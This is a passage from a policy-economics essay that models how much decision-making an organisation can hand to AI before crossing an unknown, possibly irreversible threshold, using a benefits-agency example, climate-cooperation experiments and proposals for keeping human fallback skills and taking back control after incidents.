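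Policy would also change direction as results came in. Tankov and De Angelis, in *Climate risks, tipping points and emission reduction*, study a society that doesn't know how much carbon it can emit before the climate tips and can detect the tipping only through noisy measurements. It is reluctant to cut emissions before the climate tips, but it wants to avoid the physical risks that follow. Its best policy alternates between strong and weak emission cuts as tipping seems more or less likely. Changing direction can therefore be a sensible response to new evidence, even if it looks like indecision.

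The benefits agency would behave similarly if it pulled back whenever the legacy rose above 70% and resumed when it fell below 30%. A failed test would raise the legacy from 50% to 75%, and three passes would then lower it to 60%, 43% and 27%. The agency would restore human decisions for three years and then hand them back to the software, although its true position might not have changed. This would be hard to do well, because the agency can't train and dismiss caseworkers every few years without losing the good ones. When switching is disruptive, the agency should require stronger evidence before switching in either direction.

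Judging how reliable a warning sign is requires both systems that later tipped and systems that did not. Du Plessis and colleagues warn that researchers who check a sign only against systems that tipped will overrate it, because they never see how often it appeared in systems that did not. For delegation, nobody has a set of organisations known to have crossed an irreversible threshold, so the 60% and 20% in this example would be guesses.

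Gopalan and Honnappa show that the rule people follow can also determine how soon trouble appears. In one simulation without any control on launches, debris reaches its high level about 83 time units later than it would if it responded at once. A rule that cuts launches in proportion to the buildup of debris shortens this lag to about 2.5 units, but it also blocks more launches. A rule based on the number of working satellites has a perverse effect, because it allows more launches to replace satellites destroyed in collisions. An agency that gives its software more authority whenever it runs short of caseworkers is following the same kind of rule.

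### A threshold that moves

With AI, the threshold may move as people approach it, rather than stay fixed as assumed so far, because the systems keep changing after people adopt them. A more capable system is harder to replace with human work, and people check it less. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) makes a related point about individual users. A system that only gives advice gains power as its user stops second-guessing it, and its answers affect how fast that happens. Later use will therefore change how much harm a single answer can do, even if a safety check at launch confirmed that this harm was small.

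Better safeguards can raise the threshold, but they may also make a crossing harder to reverse. In one of Gopalan and Honnappa's examples, cutting the basic failure rate of collision avoidance from 10% to 0.5% raises the threshold from 2.04 launches per unit of time to 3.19. But once the orbit has tipped, operators have to cut launches by 39% to recover, compared with 15% at the higher failure rate. Better tools for monitoring AI could have a similar effect if they let organisations delegate much more before anything goes wrong. This is only an analogy, since nobody has measured how well oversight of AI works as its workload grows.

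Suppose that rising AI capability lowers the threshold by 0.01 every year, a rate invented for illustration. An agency has reached 0.5, verified that it is still in control, and stopped delegating anything more. Under the uniform prior, its threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. In the first year, the threshold falls to the agency's level or below if it started between 0.5 and 0.51, which has a chance of 0.01 out of 0.5, or 2%. If the agency stays at 0.5, the total risk is 20% after ten years and 50% after 25. By then, the yearly risk has risen to about 4% if the threshold has not already been crossed.

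In the unknown-threshold model, stopping ended the risk, but here the agency has to keep reducing delegation by 0.01 a year to stay safe, which would bring it down to 0.4 after ten years. Reducing it that fast may be too cautious. If crossing the threshold always causes a loss of 50 and the agency would notice at once, the best plan in the running example lowers delegation about half as fast as the threshold falls. Delegation would be at about 0.45 after ten years, and the agency would have run a total risk of just under 10%. If the loss were much larger, the agency should follow the threshold down more closely.

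A falling threshold also makes a quiet record less reassuring when harm takes time to appear. In the earlier example, an agency jumped to 0.5 without checking whether it was still in control, and harm took an average of 20 years to appear. With a fixed threshold, the agency's legacy fell from 50% to 38% after ten quiet years and to 12% after 40. If the threshold falls by 0.01 a year and the agency stays at 0.5, the legacy is still 49% after ten quiet years and rises to 71% after 40, because possible new crossings replace the older ones that the quiet years have made less likely.

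## Restraint when several actors share one threshold

So far, the benefits agency has made its own choices and borne the whole loss from them. When several firms or states share a threshold, any of them can take the step that crosses it, and all of them lose. How much restraint remains depends on who bears the loss, how much each actor can see of the others' steps, and how precisely they know where the threshold is.

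### Charging only part of the premium

Suppose two AI companies are each handing more of their research to AI, and society loses control if the average of their delegation levels passes a threshold. As in the running example, one more unit of average delegation d is worth 200(1 − d) and crossing the threshold causes a loss of 50, so a planner in charge of both companies would stop at 0.5. But each company keeps the whole benefit of its own steps and bears only half the loss, so it weighs each step against only half the expected loss and continues to 0.65. The single agency reached the same level when a delay halved the present value of its loss.

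The total risk of crossing rises from 50% to 65%, although both companies understand the danger and neither wants to cross. When n companies share the loss equally, each counts only λL/n as its expected loss from a step. Ten companies would go to 0.84. If much of the loss fell on the public instead of the companies, they would go even further.

With a loss of 50, the extra risk reduces the expected joint gain only modestly, from 33 to 31 with two companies and to 24 with ten. Larger losses make the conflict much worse. With a loss of 180, the planner stops at 0.05, two companies go to 0.33 and ten go to 0.70. On average, the two companies end up 13 worse off than if neither had delegated anything, and the ten end up 61 worse off.

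Competition adds to the pressure, as Kulveit and colleagues argue. Suppose the loss is 50 again, but a company also takes customers worth 100 from its rival for each unit it adds to average delegation. The two companies then raise average delegation to 0.82 instead of 0.65. Neither gains customers overall, because each takes as many as it loses.

### How a known limit can hold

*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) shows that countries may restrain themselves without outside enforcement if they know exactly where the threshold is. Suppose they must cut emissions by 600 units in total to avoid a catastrophe. If all the others do their part, a country that does slightly less triggers the catastrophe and suffers its share of the damage. If that share is large enough, the country will do its part. The countries might also all fail to act, because none can reach 600 alone,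 but a treaty can coordinate them to make the cuts.

If the threshold's location is uncertain, a small shortfall in cuts only makes catastrophe slightly more likely. One more unit of cuts reduces the group's expected loss by the chance that this unit prevents catastrophe, multiplied by the losses of all the countries. Each country multiplies that chance by only its own loss. The two companies face the same problem with restraint. Barrett finds that uncertainty about the location can lead countries to want larger cuts as a group but make smaller ones. Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect, at least if countries care only about average outcomes.

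In Barrett's example with 20 countries and a known threshold of 600, avoiding the catastrophe is worthwhile for the group if each country would otherwise lose at least 50, and countries acting separately can manage it if each would lose at least 421. If the threshold could be anywhere from 550 to 650, the group should still remove all the risk once the loss reaches 78 per country. Countries acting separately would do so only if the loss reached about 3,150, according to the paper's formula for a country's best response. Barrett's table gives 9,923, which doesn't follow from that formula, but with either figure there is a wide range of losses at which the group should remove the risk and countries acting separately would not.

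### Ten students and a pile of poker chips

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this theory on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, playing in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group and could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few, every member lost €15, partly from a separate €20 that they couldn't spend on chips. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

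When the students knew that the group needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. All ten avoided it when the threshold was known but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, every group failed. Students in that version proposed an average target of 166 chips, compared with 152 among those who knew the threshold, but they bought an average of only 77, compared with 151. Among students who knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, while 82% of those who didn't know it bought fewer.

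Being able to communicate probably helped too. Barrett describes an earlier experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which players knew the target but could not communicate, and only half the groups reached it.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how much uncertainty it takes to break cooperation by varying the range of possible thresholds around an average of 150 chips. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the range is 10 chips wide, each additional chip within it lowers the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip is worth only €0.75 to the buyer, though €7.50 to the group. Cooperation should therefore fail once the range is wider than about 16 chips.

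| Possible threshold, in chips | What one more chip's protection is worth to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15, if it is the last chip needed | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None; one group had a 7% chance |

The results fit the prediction closely. The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results so exactly that they probably come from the same groups, which means they are not independent confirmation. The students also played for small sums, had equal resources and knew that a threshold existed within a stated range. AI companies don't know whether a threshold exists or what range it would fall in, and they differ greatly in size. The experiments are good evidence of how people respond to these incentives,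 but they can't show how strong the incentives are in AI.

### Why restraint can survive an unknown limit

Diekert is more optimistic, because in his model the users of a shared resource already know one safe level of use. For instance, they have been drawing a certain amount of water from a reservoir without letting in seawater. They only have to stay at that level, whereas Barrett's countries have to make costly cuts to get out of danger and don't know how much is enough.

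Each user compares the extra water from a further step with the risk of permanently losing its own share of the present supply. The more the present supply is worth, the less willing users are to risk it. Once the safe level is high enough, every user is content to stay there as long as the others do, which is also what a single owner would choose. If the safe level is too low, the users take one step, usually a larger one than a single owner would take, and stop if it doesn't cross the threshold.

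The two AI companies behave in a similar way. If they are already at 0.7 and have verified that people are still in control, the next unit is worth 60 to the company that takes it, which is less than that company's half of the premium, 83, so both should stay at 0.7, as a planner would. At 0.55, the next unit is worth 90 and half the premium is 56, so the companies go on, although a planner would stop.

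The number of users matters less when they are patient. In Diekert's example, a single owner would stop exploring once 38% of the resource was known to be safe, and ten users would stop at 64%. Diekert admits that the discount rate in this example is unreasonably high. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year instead of 0.8, his formulas give 34% for a single owner and 43% for ten users.

There is always a second, worse outcome, in which each user expects the others to empty the reservoir and so tries to take as much as possible first. Diekert checks how easily this fear would lead a user to abandon caution. In the example, caution is still the better choice at many starting levels for a user who sees a 50% chance that everyone else will take as much as they can.

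For AI companies, the most doubtful assumption is that a company keeps what it has if it doesn't delegate more. A user of the reservoir keeps its share of the safe supply when it holds its use steady, but an AI company may lose its customers to a rival that delegates more. With customers worth 100 at stake, another unit of delegation at 0.7 is worth 160 to the company that takes it, well above the 83 it counts against the step, so restraint breaks down. Each company also has to know what level the others have reached, which is difficult if they use their most advanced systems only internally.

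### When the one that crosses pays alone

Actors have the opposite incentive if each suffers only from its own crossing. Chen (2020), in *A revision game of experimentation on a common threshold*, studies players who save money by lowering an action, such as spending on safety, towards a threshold they all share. A player who goes below it suffers a costly breakdown and leaves the game, and the others continue, having learned from it. Players therefore lower their actions gradually, and more slowly when there are more of them, because each would rather let another player find the threshold.

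If a benefits agency in one country loses the ability to decide claims without software, its own claimants suffer, and agencies in other countries might learn to keep more caseworkers. More agencies would then mean more caution, whereas more companies sharing one threshold meant less. Chen's model also covers breakdowns that damage the other players, in which case the two effects work against each other. An assessor therefore needs to ask who would bear the loss before deciding whether competition makes a step more dangerous.

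### Successors who inherit the risk

Decision-makers can also share a threshold when they act at different times. The officials who run the benefits agency in 2040 will inherit every step their predecessors took, perhaps without knowing what those steps were. In Guillouet and Martimort's 2024 model, crossing an unknown threshold raises the chance of catastrophe, but nobody notices the crossing. If later planners can see all the earlier steps, they can work out how likely they are to have crossed it already, and can still follow the best plan.

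If they can't see those steps, they act more cautiously than the best plan requires. They can't tell when a predecessor went too far, so they remain too hopeful that the threshold is still ahead and keep trying to avoid it. Guillouet and Martimort suggest this explains why real decision-makers appeal to the precautionary principle. The abstract of their working paper adds that the excess caution does little harm to welfare.

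In *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts*, Guillouet and Martimort (2026) produce excessive boldness by changing what newcomers overlook. Each new decision-maker starts from the same fixed belief and ignores the years that have passed without a catastrophe. In the earlier example, 20 quiet years lowered the chance of a past crossing from 50% to 27%, but these newcomers would still put it at 50%. They therefore think there is less left to protect and go further than they should.

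The two results are consistent, because in both models people act boldly if they believe they have already crossed the threshold and hold back if they believe it is still ahead. Forgetting a reckless step can therefore make people too cautious, while forgetting a long safe record can make them too reckless.

This gives a limited argument for a binding precautionary rule. When newcomers are too pessimistic, the 2026 model supports a temporary cap on early steps, which the constitution imposes because it can't specify what to do in every situation. When they are too optimistic, the same formula can support a minimum level of activity, which is not what supporters of precaution intend. The proof covers only a cap that lasts for an instant, and only cases where the furthest possible threshold is either very near or very far.

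An earlier paper, *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency* (Martimort and Guillouet, 2020), models the precautionary principle as a cap on activity that nobody can adjust for a fixed period, like Switzerland's 2017 decision to ban genetically modified crops for four years. In the model, such a cap is useless if people would notice at once that the threshold had been crossed, because the decision-maker then has no reason to depart from the original plan. It can help if a crossing would go unnoticed and is unlikely to happen early. Some activity is always worthwhile in the model, so the paper supports a cap but not a complete ban.

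A cap is useful when a crossing would go unnoticed, as it probably would with delegation to AI. But Guillouet and Martimort point out that institutions with good memories have less need for blunt caps. The benefits agency could get part of what a cap offers just by recording what it has delegated, when, and how well people last performed without the software.

### Pledges and agreements on AI

Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, and its critics cite that decision in a statement covered by The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The two-company example roughly shows how much one company can achieve by holding back. If one stays at 0.5 whatever the other does, the other goes from 0.65 to 0.69, because the lower average makes its next step look safer. The average still falls to 0.60 and the total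 risk is 60% instead of 65%, but the rival's response undoes about 30% of the benefit. If one of ten companies holds back, the risk falls only from 84% to 82%.

Unilateral restraint therefore does some good in this example, but much less than joint restraint would. Losing customers to the bolder company would weaken the case for restraint, and any chance that a pause would persuade others to follow would strengthen it. The calculation leaves out both effects, so it can't show whether Anthropic was right.

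Actors need something to agree on if they are to show restraint jointly. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could still be useful, since the kind of restraint Diekert describes depends on everyone knowing which levels have turned out to be safe. However, the alerts cover visible harm, and crossing a threshold may cause none for years.

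While the threshold is unknown, even a common limit would need enforcement. If the two companies agreed to stop at 0.5, each would gain by going a little further. A charge of 50 per unit of average delegation would remove that incentive at that level, because it equals the part of the premium that falls on the other company. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend similar measures for the climate. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so joining became worthwhile once enough others had joined. Technical standards can have the same effect if each country gains more from adopting them when others do, as happened with rules to limit oil spills from tankers. Members of an AI agreement might deny outsiders government contracts or advanced chips, but this would work only if they controlled enough of either.

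An agreement may still be worth making after the threshold has been crossed. *Tipping Points and Business-as-Usual in a Global Carbon Commons* (Harrison and Lagunoff, 2015) models countries that draw on a common stock of carbon. Once the stock falls below its tipping point, countries without an agreement use it up faster, since there is little future left to save it for. But during a period the paper calls a "negotiation window", they can still prevent the collapse by switching together to the jointly best plan. Loss of control to AI would leave such a window only if people could still make institutions carry out the agreement.

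### Would a better estimate of the threshold help?

Research that located the threshold more precisely could make cooperation easier, but the poker-chip games suggest that a modest improvement would help little. Every group still suffered the loss when the range narrowed from 100 chips to 20, and cooperation recovered only when the range shrank to ten.

The AI companies would need similar precision. Suppose they are at 0.65, which they have verified to be safe, and new research shows that the threshold lies in a range that begins there. The next unit of delegation is worth 70. Two companies will stay where they are if the range is narrower than about 0.36, because each company's half of the loss, spread over such a narrow range, outweighs the benefit. Ten companies will stay only if it is narrower than about 0.07. Researchers have no agreed measure of delegation, so they are far from that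 precision. Even a reliable warning signal might come too late to act on, as Barrett and Dannenberg point out for the climate.

The opposite worry is that everyone would go right up to the limit if they had a precise estimate of it. This happened in the games, where groups that knew they needed 150 chips bought an average of 151. Both groups that failed did so because one member bought far fewer than promised. In the running example, companies that knew the threshold was 0.7 would go almost that far, while a planner who didn't know it would stop at 0.5.

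If the estimate of the threshold is right, the companies can delegate up to that limit and get more of the benefits with hardly any risk. Neither would want to cross, since a company that did would lose 25 and gain at most 4.5 from delegating further. The danger is that the estimate may be less precise than it looks. If the companies treat 0.7 as exact when the threshold could equally well be slightly above or below it, they have about a 50% chance of crossing.

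An agreement on a lower limit, such as 0.6, would leave a safety margin, but it would again need penalties. Fear of crossing a known threshold is enough to hold companies back, whereas every company would know that going to 0.62 was almost certainly harmless. Barrett jokes that a doomsday machine, programmed to set off a catastrophe at an agreed level of greenhouse gases, would solve the problem. A large, automatic fine at 0.6 would work on the same principle, provided that someone could measure when a company had reached it.

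## Carrying out an assessment and choosing what to do besides stopping

An agency with a proposal to delegate more to AI has to accept, refuse or change it without waiting for researchers to locate the threshold or for rivals to agree on a limit.

### One proposal from start to finish

Suppose the benefits agency makes 100,000 decisions a year. Its software already decides 50,000 renewals alone, and caseworkers sign the other 50,000. Managers now want the software to decide 20,000 first-time claims for back injuries without a signature.

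The officials first choose a measure of delegation. If they count signatures as human review, the step is from 0.5 to 0.7. But office records show that caseworkers open only half of the back-injury files, though they read every file in the remaining 30,000 cases. So the software already decides 60,000 cases in practice, and the real step is from 0.6 to 0.7. This share doesn't measure lost capacity, so the officials also record how well caseworkers judge back injuries without the software.

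The officials mainly fear that caseworkers will lose the skill to judge these claims and that nobody will notice for years, so they next choose a model with an unknown threshold and an average delay of 20 years. They keep the hazard-rate model as a check, because the software could also fail badly in any year. An earlier step may already have crossed the threshold, so they ask staff to decide a sample of renewals by hand. The staff do well, so the officials set the legacy to zero, which is a simplification.

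They define crossing the threshold as permanently losing the ability to decide back-injury claims without the software. They see a 3% chance that such a threshold exists above 0.6 and, if it does, think it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.6 and 1. The step covers a quarter of that range, so it has a 0.75% chance of crossing the threshold. Losing control of the whole benefits system would cost $400 million a year, and back-injury claims are a fifth of the caseload, so they put the loss at $80 million a year, which has a present value of $2 billion at a discount rate of 4%.

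Without a delay, the precautionary premium would be 0.75% of $2 billion, or $15 million. The delay multiplies it by 0.05/(0.05 + 0.04), reducing it to $8.3 million. The step saves $600,000 a year, worth $15 million, and extra errors and appeals cost $5 million. The net benefit is therefore $10 million before subtracting the premium and $1.7 million after.

The officials then change one input at a time. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

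| Change to the assessment | Premium | Value of the step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | +1.7 |
| Signatures count as review, so the step runs from 0.5 to 0.7 | 13.3 | −3.3 |
| The chance that a threshold exists is 1% | 2.8 | +7.2 |
| The chance that a threshold exists is 10% | 27.8 | −17.8 |
| The threshold, if it exists, is between 0.6 and 0.8 | 16.7 | −6.7 |
| The failure spreads to every type of claim | 41.7 | −31.7 |
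| The agency could recover 15 years after the harm begins | 3.7 | +6.3 |
| The harm appears at once | 15.0 | −5.0 |
| The discount rate is 1% | 50.0 | −10.0 |
| A yearly risk of one in 2,000 replaces the threshold | 24.7 | −14.7 |

Seven of the nine changes reverse the decision, so the original answer only weakly supports going ahead. Break-even values are more useful to record. The step stops being worthwhile if the chance of a threshold is above 3.6%, if the loss is above $2.4 billion, or if the discount rate is below 2.5%. No official can tell a 3% chance of a threshold from a 4% chance, but they can check which systems and staff the different types of claim share to investigate whether a failure would spread. A 5% chance of spreading to every claim is enough to raise the expected loss to $2.4 billion.

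The officials can also change the proposal. Suppose the agency could halve the loss by spending $100,000 a year to keep some caseworkers in practice and maintain a separate way to pay claimants. The premium would fall to $4.2 million and the safeguards would cost $2.5 million in present value, so the step would be worth $3.3 million. It would remain worthwhile as long as the chance of a threshold was below 5.4%. The officials should therefore approve the step only with the safeguards, and record what would make them reconsider, such as a failed test of unaided work or a plan to link the payment systems.

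### What it is worth to halve the loss

The running example gives a more general comparison. The threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and crossing it causes a loss L of 50. An agency that delegates step by step, and stops at level d or as soon as it crosses, can expect to gain:

200(1 − (1 − d)³)/3 − Ld

The first term is the expected benefit, allowing for the chance that a crossing ends the process early. The second is the chance of crossing multiplied by the loss.

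| Choice | Stops at | Chance of crossing | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the threshold | 1 | 100% | 16.7 |
| Follow the stopping rule | 0.50 | 50% | 33.3 |
| Halve the loss, but stop at the same level | 0.50 | 50% | 45.8 |
| Halve the loss and follow the stopping rule | 0.65 | 65% | 47.6 |
| Halve the loss and ignore the threshold | 1 | 100% | 41.7 |

Choosing the right stopping point adds about 17, and then halving the loss adds another 14. The agency should therefore be willing to give up as much as 14 for measures that halve the loss. An agency that halved the loss and ignored the threshold would even do better than one that stopped at the right point but faced the full loss. Time spent arguing over whether to stop at 0.5 or 0.6 might be better spent on making a failure less harmful.

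If the agency counts on safeguards to halve the loss from crossing the threshold, its best plan raises the chance of crossing from 50% to 65%. This is sensible if the safeguards work, since the expected loss still falls from 25 to 16. If they don't work, the agency has raised the chance of crossing without reducing the loss.

Economists use "self-insurance" for measures that reduce the size of a loss and "self-protection" for measures that reduce its probability (*Strategic Risk Reduction*, 2026). In the running example, halving the chance that a threshold exists would raise the expected gain to 61. This is worth more than halving the loss because the agency also keeps the benefits of further steps more often. But the agency has no good way to check that it has halved the chance of a threshold, whereas it can see whether it has a spare payment system.

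Halving the loss doesn't help if L is 400 or more and a threshold certainly exists, because the agency should delegate nothing either way. *Maintaining human wellbeing as socio-environmental systems undergo regime shifts* (2023), a study of environmental tipping points, found that investments in adapting to the change seem to help most when people make them well before the tipping point is crossed. The same is likely true of delegation, because an agency needs experienced people to train their replacements.

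### Keeping people able to do the work

Retaining staff can raise the threshold if practice keeps caseworkers competent at a higher level of delegation. If the agency crosses the threshold anyway, the staff who remain can reduce the loss.

Plans to fall back on people are easy to neglect. Writing about British financial firms in *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) argues that human oversight is a safeguard only if the human route has staff who can work without the AI and who practise often enough. Otherwise the fallback is "fictional". One of Shelby's examples is a customer service chatbot backed by a staffed call centre. This is safe at first, but the firm will be tempted to shrink the call centre until it can no longer take over from the chatbot.

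Better AI can weaken the human checking that an organisation falls back on when the AI fails. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation whose staff and software both check work for errors. Better software makes extra human skill less useful while the software is running, so the organisation pays for less practice. In the paper's simulation, the organisation with the weakest software caught 86.8% of errors in normal times and 75.0% when the software first failed. The one with the best software caught 99.3% in normal times and 21.5% when the software first failed. Both organisations bore the full cost of missed errors and correctly foresaw the loss of skill, but minimising average cost still left the one with the best software with a weak fallback.

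These results come from a model, in which the organisation with the best software recovered to within about six percentage points of the other after ten periods of retraining. The example therefore shows a dangerous interruption more than an irreversible loss. The loss could become irreversible if nobody were left to do the retraining, but the model doesn't include that possibility.

An organisation can instead set a minimum level of skill that staff must keep. Under a rule that staff must always be able to catch half of all errors without the software, costs in the same simulation did not rise with the two weaker versions and rose about 15% with the best one. Some industries already require practice. Gan and Gan report that a licensed nuclear reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to stay active, and anyone who falls short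 must complete 40 supervised hours before returning. An airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days.

Rules of this kind count hours or landings, which are easy to check but may not maintain the skill people would need in an emergency. Someone also has to keep count. US regulators encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, but a 2016 official audit found that the regulators were poorly equipped to determine how often pilots did so.

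Practice reduces output now. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) treats keeping workers involved, even where AI already does better, as an investment in the skill a firm needs when AI fails. That skill is also valuable to workers in the job market, so an agency that builds it may see its best-prepared caseworkers leave. The agency should probably plan for a team rather than rely on one or two experts.

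### Switching the AI off on purpose

Retraining that starts after a failure is too late for decisions that have to be made before it takes effect. In Gan and Gan's example, skill fades by 10% each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To stay above the required level throughout, the organisation has to start with about 37% more skill than it needs. An agency can find out whether it has that reserve only by testing people without the software.

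Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in files that are otherwise correct and counting how many staff find. The test must also count false alarms, because a caseworker who rejects every file catches every error. The standard measure of skill, written d′ and unrelated to the delegation level d, is:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct files wrongly flagged)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. A team that catches 50% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct files scores 1.64. A team that catches 80% and wrongly flags 20% scores 1.68. The second team catches more errors mostly because it is more willing to flag files. Catching 90% while wrongly flagging only 5% would require a score of 2.93.

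With 100 faulty files and 100 correct ones, the margin of error is wide enough that one period's decline could fall within it. The test can still distinguish a team that catches half of the errors from one that catches 90%. Testing the software by itself on the same files is also useful, since its accuracy can fall without any outage. Shelby describes a credit-scoring model that processes every application on time but becomes steadily less accurate for a new group of customers.

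The speed of the response matters as well as the score. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) proposes removing the tool temporarily and measuring how long people take to notice a problem, get help and recover. It treats rising output with AI while performance without it weakens as a sign that the fallback is eroding. A drill will miss much of this if managers announce it a month ahead and every expert is present.

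Drills mostly reveal lost capacity, and an annual one is too rare to do much to preserve it. *The enrichment paradox* found that doing 20% of tasks without AI nearly doubles the level at which skill settles, and that frequent AI failures have a similar effect. With fairly capable AI, human capability settles at 0.127 if the AI never fails and at 0.346 if it is unavailable a quarter of the time. Even the higher figure is well below 0.5, the paper's mark for resilience. An agency that wants to maintain skill has to budget for regular practice as well as an annual drill, such as closing the software for an afternoon.

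If a drill goes badly, the agency can pause the least urgent decisions or tell staff to refer more doubtful cases for a second look, instead of returning all the work to people. In Gan and Gan's simulation, accepting false alarms on 20% of correct files instead of 5% raised the share of errors caught at the start of an outage from 21.5% to 50.6%. However, more false alarms mean longer waits for claimants.

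### Limiting what one failure can reach

Separation reduces the loss from crossing the threshold but doesn't make crossing it less likely. In the back-injury assessment, a failure confined to one type of claim cost $2 billion, and one that spread to every claim cost $10 billion. Separate payment systems, and staff who don't all depend on the same software, would help keep the loss near the lower figure.

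Separation has to extend to suppliers. Shelby describes a firm that uses one AI provider for customer service, internal tools and reading documents. Perhaps none of these uses is critical, but all of them would fail if the provider did. An agency can reduce this risk by designing its systems so that another provider's model can take over. That doesn't protect human skill, though, because caseworkers who switch from one company's software to another's get no more practice at doing the work themselves.

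Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, propose limiting AI's authority instead of trying to prove that it will always behave correctly. AI should not be able to make decisions that are very hard to reverse, directly control critical resources such as weapons, energy systems or large accounts, or expand its own powers faster than a small rate that outsiders set and review. They measure a system's control by multiplying the number of decisions it makes by how much each matters, how widely each takes effect, and the share that take effect without meaningful human reversal. By their definition, control passes to AI when AI scores higher than any human institution and has some authority in one of the three restricted areas.

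Shu and Wei present a theorem that the three limits keep people in control. The proof has a gap, because the third limit restricts how fast the AI's powers grow but not how far, and none of the limits restricts how many ordinary decisions the AI makes. Under their own measure, a system could gain control by making more and more ordinary decisions. They also acknowledge that nobody has calibrated the model. The limits may still be good policy, since an AI that can't move money or grant itself access can do less damage in a single failure.

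They fit gradual loss of control less well. No single back-injury decision is irreversible, but if AI makes 20,000 of them a year, the agency could lose its experts. Managers often take the steps that make it hard to go back, such as cancelling the training course or closing the old payment system. Shu and Wei describe this drift, including staff cuts and neglected procedures for unusual cases. The agency could therefore extend their principle to its managers and require outside approval before anyone removes a fallback. The approval has to be more than a signature. Shu and Wei argue that human control is real only if people can reconstruct a decision, reverse it and interrupt the process.

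### Taking control back after incidents

Many organisations would prefer to let AI work until problems appear and then step in. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) calculates when to step in if one error makes others more likely. For instance, a coding agent that misreads a test may edit the wrong file and then misread the result of its own edit.

In their model, a Hawkes process, AI errors occur at a background rate, and each error raises the expected rate by an amount that fades over time. Suppose the benefits software has a background rate of one serious error a month, and each new error adds one a month to the expected rate, with that increase halving every week. After three errors on the same day, the expected rate is four a month. It falls to 2.5 after a week without errors and to 1.75 after two. The agency might put caseworkers in charge when the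 rate rises above three and hand the work back to the software when it falls below two.

Yan and colleagues found some evidence for this pattern in records of AI agents' work. Knowing about past errors improved predictions in 78 coding sessions with 52 incidents, and in a separate set of 9,017 agent decisions with 270 failures. They call these analyses exploratory, and the first used provisional error labels.

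They then trained a program to choose when to switch control in a simulated project, weighing the quality of the work against its risks, the cost of human time and a fee for each handover. The program did better than leaving either the AI or the human in charge throughout. When the AI started in charge, the human was in control for 0.9% of the time if errors triggered few others, and 73.6% if they triggered three times as many. The cost of human operation mattered about as much. Raising its fixed part from 25% below normal to 25% above reduced the human's share of the time from 76.0% to 13.7%. An agency short of staff would therefore take control back less readily, even if its software were no safer.

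This rule suits visible errors that people can still correct. It fails if crossing the threshold produces no incidents, because the error rate would stay low and the rule would keep the software in charge. Better software makes this problem worse, because when there are fewer errors, people go longer without doing the work and lose more skill. Yan and colleagues assume that the supervisor sees incidents promptly, and leave delayed detection to future work. Their simulated human also stays equally capable however long the AI has been in charge, so the model omits the case where someone decides to take back control and can't.

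An agency can keep the incident rule for ordinary errors and add a second rule based on caseworkers' ability to do the work themselves. If caseworkers fail a drill, or if too few can still decide claims alone, the agency returns a share of the work to people, even if the software has made no mistakes. This rule can work in the years when a threshold may have been crossed but no harm is visible, provided there are still people who can take the work.

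### How assessments go wrong

The prior is the easiest input to manipulate. Officials who wanted the back-injury step could lower the chance of a threshold from 3% to 1%, those who opposed it could raise the figure to 10%, and nobody could prove either group wrong. An estimate is suspicious if it appeared only after the savings were known, if it lies just on the convenient side of the break-even value, or if it changes from one proposal to the next without new evidence. The agency can reduce the temptation by asking for the prior before it calculates the benefits, from people who don't know which answer would favour the project.

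The assessment form itself can be biased. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which federal departments must complete for automated decisions, sensibly includes questions about how long a decision's effects last and whether they are reversible. But departments are instructed to choose the lowest score when they don't know an answer, so ignorance reduces the measured risk. Safeguards reduce the risk score by 15% if a department earns at least 80% of the available points for them, and otherwise don't reduce it at all. This limit prevents departments from explaining away a serious risk, but it also gives little credit for a measure that halves the loss.

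An assessment can also wrongly treat waiting as free. In the back-injury case, postponing the step for two years while consultants study it gives up about $800,000 and adds the consultants' fees. The delay may be worth that if the study could change the decision. Waiting can cost much more. Blake, in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI to find problems in food-assistance cases. Most US states with payment error rates of 6% or more will eventually have to pay part of the benefits themselves, and the national rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025.

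Avoiding that charge saves a state money, but for the country as a whole it mostly shifts the expense from one government to another, so an assessment of the public interest should leave out the saving. It should include the people who receive too little because of errors that better software would have caught, and those who would lose benefits because of new errors. If the assessment lists no harm from refusing the step, the assessors have probably not asked who the delay would harm.

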